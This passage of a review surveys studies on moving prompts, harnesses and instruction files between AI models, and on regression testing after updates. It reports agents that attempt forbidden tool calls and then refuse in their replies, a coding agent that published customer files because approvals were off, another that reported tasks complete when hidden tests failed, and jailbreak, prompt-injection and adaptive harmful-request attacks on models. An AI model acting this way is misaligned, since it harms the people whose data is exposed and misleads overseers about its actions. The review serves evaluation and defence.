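| Phishing, matching domains | 30.1% | 19.2% |
| Legitimate, benchmark | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Legitimate, different domains | 72% | 89% |

Both models blocked far more of the legitimate messages with different domains than of the phishing messages with matching ones, so the rule would do more harm than good if the mail consisted only of these two kinds.

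The models could spot most of these attacks. Averaged over all 11, they blocked 81% of the phishing emails with matching domains under a minimal prompt with no rule, but 43% under the matching rule. When Litvak examined 281 longer explanations for letting such emails through, 98% cited the match between the domains. Grok wrote that a suspicious address in one email "does not override domain consistency".

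This is the main measured case of the problem with the wholesaler's prompt, whose sentence about verified employees became false on a public website. The models followed the prompt correctly, but one of its assumptions no longer held. Using a different model would have helped only in some cases. For eight of the 11 models, the block rate was at least 26 percentage points lower for phishing with matching domains than for other phishing, while Qwen 3's was only slightly lower. Only 73 phishing emails had matching domains, so each model's block rate for them has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points.

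Litvak tried to fix the rule by letting the model block an email with matching domains if something else about it looked suspicious. GPT-4o-mini then caught 77% of the phishing with matching domains, up from 30%, and its false alarm rate rose by only 4.4 points. Among the ten models that improved at catching this kind of phishing, the rise in false alarms ranged from 2.6 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 65 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, which then blocked two thirds of legitimate mail. Qwen 3 didn't improve, and its catch rate for other phishing fell by 14 points.

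The difference is probably due to how each model interprets a vague word like "suspicious". Deciding whether an email's context is plausible leaves much more room for interpretation than comparing two domains.

The repaired prompt also can't supply facts that the models lack. The models couldn't look up a domain's registration date, so they judged domains by their names, and GPT-4o-mini called one attacker's domain "established". In a final test, three models let through seven to nine of ten difficult phishing emails. Litvak had chosen those ten because they had already fooled all three models, so the result is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. The models' stated reasons are more informative because they show that even a careful reader would need information from outside the email.

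Litvak chose fast, inexpensive models, none of which is a current flagship. Newer models may handle the permission better, but they still could not work out a domain's age from its name.

### Refusals in words and in action

An agent with tools can write one thing and do another, unlike an email assistant that makes its decision by answering "block". Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested this in *Mind the GAP* with six models in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. The agents had mock tools that returned planted personal data, and most requests tried to get the agents to retrieve information they shouldn't access. Some requests used a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's training, such as asking it to play an "evil confidant".

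Each agent had a system prompt for its role, which came in three versions. One was neutral. Another added a paragraph about checking that an action is authorized before calling a tool. The third added encouragement to use tools, including the sentence "Use all available tools to provide the most complete answer possible." These are the shares of runs in which the agent attempted no forbidden tool call:

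| Model | Neutral | Safety paragraph | Tool encouragement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

The safety paragraph helped every model, by between 15 and 42 points. Someone who moved it from GPT-5.2 to Grok 4.1 Fast would lose almost half the improvement. Encouraging tool use increased forbidden calls on five models but reduced them on DeepSeek V3.2.

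When encouraged, DeepSeek made no tool calls in 35% of its runs, up from 7%. Such runs automatically count as safe, so the model doesn't seem to have become more careful. Nobody has explained why encouragement led it to use its tools less.

The same way of counting inflates Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, because it called no tools in 74% of its neutral runs. Among neutral runs with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% were free of forbidden calls across the six models. These percentages were bound to be low, because in four of the six fields any call to a tool that accessed the data counted as forbidden. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether an agent starts using the tools when it shouldn't. That is useful to someone reusing a prompt, but it doesn't show how well the agent tells permitted calls from forbidden ones.

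Cartagena and Teixeira also compared the agents' tool calls with their written replies. An agent can make several tool calls before its final reply, so it may query and read patient records and then refuse to share them. The reply looks safe even though the agent has already accessed the records. A refusal at that point would also come too late to stop a tool call that deleted a file or sent a payment.

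GPT-5.2 often refused in its final reply after attempting a forbidden call. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, it refused in its final reply in 266 runs and had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The safety paragraph made this mismatch rarer, but the six models still produced 219 such runs with it, about three quarters of them with exactly one forbidden call.

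A test of a copied prompt has to log the agent's tool calls, because a developer who read only the replies would count all 219 as successes. For the same reason, Gupta and Tanwisuth's results on written refusals can't show how an agent given their prompts would act. Blocking forbidden calls in the harness kept more of the personal data out of the replies, but the models attempted those calls about as often as before.

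### Prompts on weaker and stronger models

Developers often move a prompt to a smaller model to save money. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. Its prompts are meant to protect an automatic essay grader from students who hide instructions in their work to get a better mark. Software alternately improved an attack prompt and a defence prompt on GPT-4.1-mini. After eight rounds, the researchers tested the defence prompt on 143 student submissions with hidden instructions and 100 without, then gave the same prompt to other models. In a separate experiment, they ran four rounds of the procedure on some of the other models to develop a prompt for each.

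| Model | Attacks detected with GPT-4.1-mini's prompt | Attacks detected with the model's own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 89% |

Liu and colleagues describe the prompt as highly transferable. This is fair for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did better than the model the prompt came from. But GPT-4.1-nano missed 85% of the attacks, and a teacher could easily have overlooked this failure in normal use because the model flagged none of the honest essays.

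Judging by the last column, the two small models seem to have failed for different reasons. Flash-Lite could do the task, but the borrowed prompt didn't suit it. With a prompt of its own, it detected 89% of the attacks, although it also flagged 19% of honest essays. GPT-4.1-nano did poorly with either prompt, so better wording would probably not have been enough. A developer can't tell whether to rewrite the prompt or choose another model without trying both prompts.

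Adding safety instructions to the system prompt may make little difference to stronger models. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 tasks, such as managing a calendar or looking up a customer's orders. In about a third of the tasks, something went wrong, such as a tool returning an error or text containing an injected instruction. Adding safety instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's overall score by 0.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4, and lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3. These changes may well be due to chance, since 0.3 points is about two tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 5.5 points, the most of any model.

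Naik and colleagues suggest that capable models have already learned what the instructions contain. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit well with Cartagena and Teixeira's results, where a safety paragraph reduced forbidden calls by GPT-5.2 far more than by DeepSeek V3.2. Cartagena and Teixeira counted the calls their paragraph warned against, while Guardian Agent Bench counts any failure to complete the task correctly. More than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures on that benchmark came from leaving out a necessary tool call, which advice to be careful is unlikely to fix and might even make worse. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro are also different models.

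A stronger new model is therefore not reason enough to delete safety instructions from a prompt, because an instruction that adds nothing on routine tasks may still matter when someone tries to misuse the agent. Checks in the harness before each tool call helped all six models that Naik and colleagues tested, and helped each of them more than the added instructions did.

### Optimized prompts often transfer

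Other experiments give a more favourable picture of reuse. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used software to search for prompts that help models solve chess puzzles. They took the best prompt for each of seven models and gave it, unchanged, to the others. In 31 of 49 such pairings, the receiving model did better than it had with a basic one-sentence prompt. It did worse in 16 and the same in two.

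Many of these changes were small. The test had 559 puzzles, so each puzzle is worth 0.18 points. The most portable prompt, which came from a model called Jev 1.13, improved the scores of all seven other models, by as little as one puzzle and as much as 3.1 points. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. A prompt's gain on its original model was therefore a poor guide to its effect on other models.

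The contents of the prompts may explain some of this. Jev can't write text and only chooses among the legal moves, so instructions about how to format answers could hardly have helped it. That left only the chess advice to improve, which another model can also use. Examples made up an average of 78% of the text in the best prompts for Flash Lite, and they may have suited that model in particular. Lesort and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

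Shortened prompts show a similar pattern. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, started with a long worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. For each of six models, software deleted as much of the example as it could without changing that model's output. The researchers then gave each shortened version to the five other models. With the models set to give their most likely answer, 22 of the 30 pairings produced formulas in a usable form, but only eight matched the results of the full prompt every time. When the models sampled more freely, 28 pairings produced formulas in a usable form, and seven matched every time.

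The versions that kept more of the structure generally worked better on other models. Other models averaged 97% accuracy with Gemma 2 9B's version, which had about 90 tokens, but only about 49% with Llama 3.3 70B's, which had about 29. Llama 3.3 70B could apparently fill in what its version left out, but the other models often couldn't. Trimming a prompt to save money is therefore likely to make it more dependent on the model it was trimmed for.

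Neither experiment measured safety, where a bad transfer could do more harm than a failed chess puzzle. If a third of transferred safety prompts did harm, the average gain would not help the deployers affected.

### Which instructions seem portable

No experiment has systematically compared different kinds of instruction, so any ranking of them is tentative. Broad instructions to be more or less cautious seem to push most models in the same direction. Refusal prompts lowered the threshold of all 13 models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, and the safety paragraph reduced forbidden tool calls in all six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested. But the size of the effect varies so much between models that a prompt with an acceptable rate of false alarms on one may be unusable on another.

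Rules that call for a concrete check on text the model can see, such as comparing two domains, seem to transfer best between models. They also depend the most on the setting, because they replace the model's general judgement with one fact about the data. A developer who copies such a rule should find out what it assumes before testing how well the new model follows it.

Instructions that leave a lot to the model's discretion transfer poorly between models. Litvak's permission to block anything suspicious is the best example, and the AEGIS prompt, which asks the model to look for subtle or indirect attempts to influence a grade, is another. Examples included in a prompt and heavily shortened text also seem more likely to depend on a particular model, though the evidence comes from chess puzzles and one formatting task.

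Two models can behave similarly on a test set but rely on different sentences in the input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time from the input and recorded how each model's confidence changed. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the figure for the effects of removing a sentence was only 45%. A developer who deletes a line from a system prompt because one model ignored it in testing could therefore break the prompt for another model that depends on it.

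The remedy is to test the prompt on the model that will run it, and to test again when the provider replaces that model with a newer version. Testing can be inexpensive. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment cost about $120 in total, or less than $7 on average for each of the 18 combinations of model and system prompt, with nearly a thousand runs per combination.

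## Experiments that move tools and instruction files between agents

Developers also keep the same model but change the tools and instructions around it. They might download a ready-made research agent and connect it to the model they already use, or copy a single rules file into a project where colleagues use different coding agents. Researchers have tested both cases.

### The same models inside scientific agents

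*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first on their own and then inside five harnesses that other researchers had built for scientific work. The model and the requests stayed the same, so any difference beyond chance came from the harness.

In the direct test, each model answered every request three times, and the request counted against it if at least one answer was harmful. In the adaptive test, software adjusted its requests to the model's earlier answers. These are the shares of requests that led to a harmful answer from two of the models:

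| Harness | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, adaptive | GPT-5.5, direct | GPT-5.5, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 56% | 4% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 36% | 8% | 60% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 76% | 8% | 60% |
| Biomni | 24% | 76% | 14% | 56% |
| STELLA | 2% | 62% | 4% | 54% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 58% | 50% | 38% |

When GPT-5.5 ran alone, the adaptive test got harmful answers to one of the 50 requests (2%). When the model ran in the harnesses, the test got harmful answers to 19 to 30. Lee and colleagues ran this test once per combination because of its cost, so the 2% is rough, but the upper end of its 95% interval is about 11%, far below the lowest harness result of 38%.

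A developer who tested STELLA with a fixed list of requests would have missed the problem. On direct requests, all four models did as well or slightly better inside STELLA than alone, and GPT-5.5 also did so on two standard ways of rewording them. Yet the adaptive test succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-5.5 in STELLA.

Harnesses don't always make a model less safe. CACTUS lowered GPT-5.2's rate in the adaptive test by 20 percentage points. GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, was less affected than the others. None of the harnesses raised its rate on direct requests, but its rate in the adaptive test rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%.

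Some of that apparent safety may be due to incompetence. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of direct requests when used alone and only 9% inside DrugAgent, but the share of harmful answers stayed the same. Many of the answers that were neither refusals nor harmful may have been incomplete or wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to prevent harm for long as models improve. GPT-5.5 judged whether the answers were harmful, and no chemist checked whether they were correct, so the figures are better for comparing set-ups than for estimating real danger.

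### Which part of the harness matters

A harness adds its own instructions, tools, sometimes a memory, and a procedure that may call the model many times for one request. Lee and colleagues tried removing tools and memory. With GPT-5.5, STELLA's adaptive rate fell from 54% to 52% without external tools and rose to 56% without memory. Biomni's rate rose from 56% to 60% without tools. These differences amount to one or two requests, so neither tools nor memory seems to be the main cause. The test isn't conclusive, because STELLA kept a code interpreter that it needs to produce its answers.

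A gain in scientific ability doesn't explain the change in compliance either. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 76% without making it more compliant with direct requests. DrugAgent lowered the score to 28% and made the model far more compliant.

That leaves the harness's instructions and the way it divides up the work. There is some evidence about instructions from coding agents. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, ran 11 models in up to five harnesses on 212 programming tasks. Each task contained a hazard, such as an untrusted software package, a request to weaken a security setting, or a hostile skill (a case that attack experiments examine more closely). Programs checked files and server logs to see whether the agent had caused harm. Each agent also had to complete a harmless version of the task in all four attempts, or the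 task didn't count towards its score. These are the percentages of the counted tasks on which five of the models caused harm at least once in four runs:

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | not tested | 56.5 | 57.4 |
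| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | not tested | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |

GLM-5.3 completed the harmless versions equally often in Mini-SWE-agent and Codex, so the difference between 28.4% and 77.0% isn't due to ability. Feng and colleagues suspect the difference comes from Codex's system prompt, which includes the instruction to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction.

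In one run in Codex, a user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download a company's internal support files. The model recognized that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. But it published the files, reasoning that it couldn't stop to ask because it had been instructed to work autonomously and the approval setting was "never". The researchers had turned approvals off so that the agent could work without a human, but the model took the setting as a reason not to ask. A developer who turns off approvals for convenience may therefore also be changing what the model thinks it should do. In another run with the same instructions, Kimi-K3 decided that they were "about completing tasks autonomously, not about bypassing safety judgment" and stopped.

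This explanation comes from reading transcripts, not from a test with the instruction removed. It is probably incomplete, because GLM-5.3 also caused harm 17 points more often in Pi than in Mini-SWE-agent, and neither has the instruction. The three other models in the table that ran in Codex did only 3 to 5 points worse there than in Mini-SWE-agent, so if the instruction is responsible for GLM-5.3's result, its effect depends heavily on the model.

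Splitting a task across several model calls can also change how safe the answers are. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models in three simple harnesses and scored about 60,000 answers to questions on bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals. One harness let the model reason in steps and use small tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticize the answer. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. The third split every question into parts and sent them to separate calls of the model, which lowered the share by 7.3 points.

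Most of these were multiple-choice questions, and the split usually removed the answer options from the separate calls. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a change in the test more than a change in the model's safety. The average also combines opposite effects. On questions that test whether a model adopts the user's opinion, splitting lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

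Something similar could happen with harmful requests. If a harness sends the model only a narrow technical question, that call may not reveal the purpose that would have made the model refuse the whole request. Lee and colleagues didn't test this in the scientific harnesses. Gringras's main experiment used no production agents and no adaptive attack, so the small averages don't show that the scientific harnesses are harmless.

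### One instruction file in four coding agents

An instruction file is much easier to move than a harness. For *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), Sandeep Dhuri gave four coding agents the same 278-word file of rules for secure, reliable code. The agents worked on small web applications that Dhuri had written, with a three-step task for each. Claude Code worked on 20 of them and the other agents mostly on 12. Each agent also did the tasks without a file and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the run and scored the results with tests that the agents couldn't see:

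| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI's score fell by almost a third with the rules file, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI passed every test with the neutral file, so the length of the rules file didn't cause the drop.

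The cause was a rule about repeated requests. If a network fails during a payment, the customer's software may resend the request, and the server must not charge twice. Senders commonly attach a unique key so that the server can recognize a repeat. The file required any part of the program that might receive repeated requests to demand such a key, and gave "webhooks, payment calls" as examples. It also required agents to implement exactly what each task asked, but the tasks didn't mention a key.

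Three agents followed the task, but Codex CLI followed the rule and wrote code that required a key even in functions unrelated to payments, such as one that issues access keys. The code failed Dhuri's tests, which never sent a key, but passed the agent's own tests. In 11 of its 36 steps under the file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests, so a developer who relied on the report would have had no reason to check further.

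Codex CLI's reading was defensible. Another line of the file told agents to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement, provided it was consistent with the task. The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's view of what the tasks required, and a bank might have preferred the stricter version. But software that rejects every request lacking an unexpected key would still break the programs that depend on it.

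Dhuri reused the file, nearly unchanged, from an earlier experiment in which it reduced defects in code that a model wrote in a single reply. Dhuri did not reconcile it with the new tasks. In the new experiment, there were no defects for it to prevent. A checker flagged 31 possible bugs across all the conditions, and every one was a false alarm.

The size of Codex CLI's loss is uncertain. Almost every combination of agent, application and file ran only once. The loss came from six applications, and the 11 mistaken reports came from just four, because later steps built on the first mistake. Each agent also ran a different model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Codex CLI's harness from that of its model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

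Dhuri also tested whether a file could keep agents from forbidden actions. Three of the agents faced situations that tempted them to use a prohibited route into a service, take a destructive shortcut, obey a planted instruction or install a planted package. Permission prompts were off so that only the file would restrain them. In some runs, a *gate*, a filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests, stood between the agent and the service.

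Because of a script error, all runs with no file or with the rules file had the gate in the first three situations, so the main question was not tested. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 3 of 45 gated runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five of these runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek. In the package situation, which had no gate, no agent installed the package, with or without the rules file.

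One result hints that the file mattered. In all five runs without a file and four of five with the neutral file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. The rules file for this situation told agents never to use a credential they hadn't been given. With it, no found token reached the service, but in one run the gate had to block an attempt, so the rule evidently didn't work every time. Five runs are also too few to rely on.

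### Whether instruction files help at all

Copying an instruction file might be worth the risk if such files usually made agents much better. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study at ETH Zurich, tested this with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 300 standard programming problems and 138 new ones. The new problems came from 12 projects whose developers had written their own instruction files.

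The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, while files that the agents had generated lowered it by 0.5 points on the standard problems and 2 points on the new ones. All three differences could be due to chance. The increase in cost was clearer, at 20% to 23% per task with generated files and up to 19% with developers' files. Agents with a file ran more tests and read more of the project, but didn't find the relevant code any sooner.

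Agents followed the instruction files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Copying a file carelessly is therefore risky, because an agent may follow an instruction whether or not it suits the project.

Gloaguen and colleagues also gave two weaker models files that stronger models had generated for the same projects. The weaker models' success rate was 2% higher on the standard problems and 3% lower on the new ones than with their own files. A generated file therefore seems to work about as well for another model as for the one that wrote it, at least within the same project. The researchers did not measure security or refusals.

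In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Codex 124 small programming tasks from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output fell by 17%. But they didn't systematically check whether the code was correct, so an agent that did less thorough work would also have looked more efficient. They also chose files that described the project's structure and conventions, and tasks that changed at most 100 lines.

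The content of a file may explain some of the disagreement. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in Claude Code or Codex, but the experiment had only 17 tasks and could easily have missed a large effect. In one project, the file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran it less often and finished about 23% sooner, while Codex's running time didn't change. Khatri found this only after looking through the results, and it rests on five tasks, but such a warning plausibly saves time. In a project with fast tests, the same warning would be useless or even harmful.

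*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether compliance with a rule depends on its position in a file, the file's length, or whether the text is split across several files. The file gave Claude Code a trivial instruction, to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. The 1,650 sessions included controls with no file, in which the comment never appeared. In the main experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compliance was between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500, and whether the instruction came first, last or in between. Splitting the text across several files had no detectable effect.

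Adding a second file that forbade comments inside functions also made no difference, with compliance at 63.7% without it and 64.1% with it. Two differences between the studies may explain why clashing rules had no such effect here but cut Codex CLI's score by a third in Dhuri's test. McMillan tested only Claude Code, which also coped well with Dhuri's rules. McMillan's instruction also needed no interpretation, whereas Dhuri's required agents to judge which requests might be repeated. Agents are more likely to interpret a rule differently when its scope is open.

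The task affected compliance more than the layout did. Claude Code added the comment to 71% of functions when it built a new page and to 45% when it reworked an existing menu. Compliance also tended to fall as Claude Code wrote more functions in a session, though McMillan noticed this only during the analysis. A developer who tests a copied rule on one short task may therefore overestimate how reliably the agent will follow it.

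### What a test of the model alone can establish

A model's safety record is still useful for choosing between models. Feng and colleagues tested nine models in both Mini-SWE-agent, which adds little to the model, and Codex. Eight of the nine kept the same order relative to each other when ranked by how often they caused harm. The exception was GLM-5.3, which ranked second safest in Mini-SWE-agent but seventh in Codex. A developer who had seen only its Mini-SWE-agent results would have had no warning of this drop.

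A model's bad safety results seem to carry over to agents built on it more reliably than its good ones. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 56% of the requests in the adaptive chemistry test when it ran alone, and to at least 36% in every harness. The other three models had rates of 2% to 10% alone and 8% to 66% in the harnesses. A poor result for the model alone is thus a good reason for concern about an agent built on it, but a good result isn't enough to approve the agent.

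Lee and colleagues recommend testing the complete agent and repeating the test when its model, procedure, instructions or tools change. They also recommend running the same requests on the bare model, since otherwise a developer can't tell whether a weakness came from the model or the harness.

Testing the model alone can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is, because the test leaves out controls that could stop a harmful action. The coding experiments have a similar limit because Feng and colleagues turned off permission checks in Claude Code and Codex, and Dhuri turned them off in all four agents. A deployer should test with the controls the product will use and log every attempted tool call, as with a copied prompt.

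## Before-and-after tests of model updates

Most deployers send requests to a model on a provider's servers, so the model may change even if they change nothing in their own configuration. A before-and-after test runs the same cases on the old and new models and compares the results.

### How the model under a prompt changes

The model name in a request may be an *alias*, which the provider can point at any model. OpenAI, for example, routes requests for `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`. If a provider points an alias at a newer model, every application that uses the alias switches at once, whether or not anyone has tested the application with the new model.

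Providers also retire models. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how this affected their company, Tursio, which makes software for searching business databases. Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but OpenAI soon gave only three months' notice that it would retire that model too, so Tursio had to move again. Other deployers switch by choice, because a new model is better or an old one has become cheaper.

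A provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into the output. Developers saw no change in the API.

Some of the text that a model receives may also come from the provider. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, even though his system prompt said only "speak french". He concluded that OpenAI was probably adding a hidden system prompt. If so, OpenAI could edit that text at any time. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, and Willison (2026) found two for Claude Haiku 4.5, dated October 2025 and January 2026, so app users had the same model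 under different instructions in those months.

Chishti and colleagues recount that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They add that another group was recommending regression tests for prompts by 2024. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date.

### Regression rate

The usual way to compare two models is by their average scores, but a deployer also needs to know what the new model breaks. The *regression rate* measures this:

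regression rate = cases right before and wrong after ÷ cases right before

In an invented example, a deployer runs the same 1,000 test cases on an old model and a new one. The old model gets 800 right and the new one gets 850. The new model solves 110 of the 200 cases the old one failed, but fails 60 of the 800 the old one got right. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, even though the regression rate is 60 ÷ 800, or 7.5%.

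The averages alone couldn't have revealed this, because a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is compatible with any regression rate from zero to about 19%. The rate would be zero if the old model had also failed all 150 cases the new model gets wrong, and 150 ÷ 800 if it had got them all right. New errors on cases the old model got right can also do more harm than ordinary errors, because people may have stopped checking answers that used to be reliable.

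Some apparent regressions are due to chance. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) explains that models can answer the same input differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If the old model has a 50% chance of getting each of 40 of the 1,000 cases right, it will get about 20 of them right, and about 10 of those wrong when asked again. Compared with itself, it would have a regression rate of 10 out of the 800 cases it first got right, or 1.25%. A deployer can estimate this baseline by running the old model twice.

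### Lost cases in relevance grading

Search developers use models to grade how well a passage answers a query, which saves paying human judges. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran the same two grading prompts on successive versions of models from six families. They compared the models' grades, from 0 to 3, with human grades from two standard collections.

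One prompt, UMBRELA, asks the model directly for a grade. The other, EXAM, has the model rate how well the passage answers each of several questions about the query, then converts the ratings into a grade. The researchers used the same questions for all versions within a family.

| Update | Prompt | Correct grades, old and new | Correct grades lost, as a share of all grades | Approximate regression rate |
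|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | UMBRELA | 53%, 58% | 5.7% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 48%, 49% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 43%, 50% | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 49%, 53% | 11.5% | 24% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 58%, 37% | 28.0% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | 45%, 48% | 11.5% | 26% |

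Yu and colleagues call the percentages in the fourth column regression rates and describe them as shares of the grades that the old model got right, but the figures are consistent only as shares of all grades. GPT-4o Mini was right 58% of the time under UMBRELA, so losing 28% of its correct grades would lower accuracy by at most 16 points, yet accuracy fell by 21 points. The last column therefore divides the losses by the old model's accuracy, averaged over the two collections.

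The Flash Lite update raised accuracy by 5 points, but the new version got about one in nine of the grades that the old version had gotten right wrong. The update from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash was less disruptive, perhaps because Google released all the versions from 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months and changed less each time.

EXAM lost more correct grades than UMBRELA in most updates. Yu and colleagues suspect that a procedure with many steps gives a small change in the model more chances to alter the result. But in the update to GPT-5 Mini, accuracy fell by 21 points under UMBRELA and rose by 4 under EXAM. An upgrade that went well with one developer's prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will go well with another's.

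The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort the regressions in the Gemini Flash family by cause. Under UMBRELA, 31% came from giving too much weight to one aspect of a passage. Under EXAM, 33% came from judging slightly relevant passages irrelevant, and in 18% the final score contradicted the model's own reasoning. A manual check of 50 cases supported the labels, but some of the mistakes Gemini 3.8 Flash classified were its own.

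The smallest regression rates could partly be noise. Three repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical totals, but individual grades can rise and fall without changing the total. A change from 3 to 2 also counts as a regression, although it may not matter to a search engine. Neither problem could plausibly explain a rate of 48%.

Returning to an older model can also make a system less accurate on some inputs. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost correct grades on 6.7% of all pairs, while moving back lost them on 21.8%. A deployer who switches to an older model to save money needs the same tests as one who upgrades.

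### Predicting which cases will break

If deployers could predict which requests an update would break, they could send only those to a person or to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to predict this in six updates of small open-weight models. In one example of a broken request, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

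The candidate signals included the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how differently the two versions rated the same text. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranked a broken case as riskier than one that still worked, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No signal was best across all tasks and updates.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 for updates within a model family when measured only on questions the old model had answered correctly. A deployer can't identify those questions without an answer key. Across all questions, confidence scored 0.59 to 0.63. Comparing the two versions helped more often on programming and difficult maths, but not for every update.

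How hard a case was for the old model only partly explained whether it broke. The old model's low confidence predicted breakage fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on one programming test, with scores of 0.44 to 0.64.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three updates they discuss, the better signal caught between 29% and 40% of the broken cases. Only one of the three showed a clear overall gain, because the old model also fails on requests the new one handles well. That gain was 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. The researchers had chosen the signals after seeing the results.

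Most of these signals also require access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial APIs don't provide. So in practice, deployers of commercial models have to find regressions by running their own test cases.

### Prompt migration at Tursio

*Prompt migration* means revising prompts so that an application keeps working on a new model. Tursio's software turns questions such as "Show top 3 city by lineitem count before Dec 2003" into database operations. It passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, it passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

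Even small declines like these can affect many user questions, because each question triggers 33 model calls on average. If each call failed independently 1% of the time, a question with 33 calls would have a 28% chance of at least one failure.

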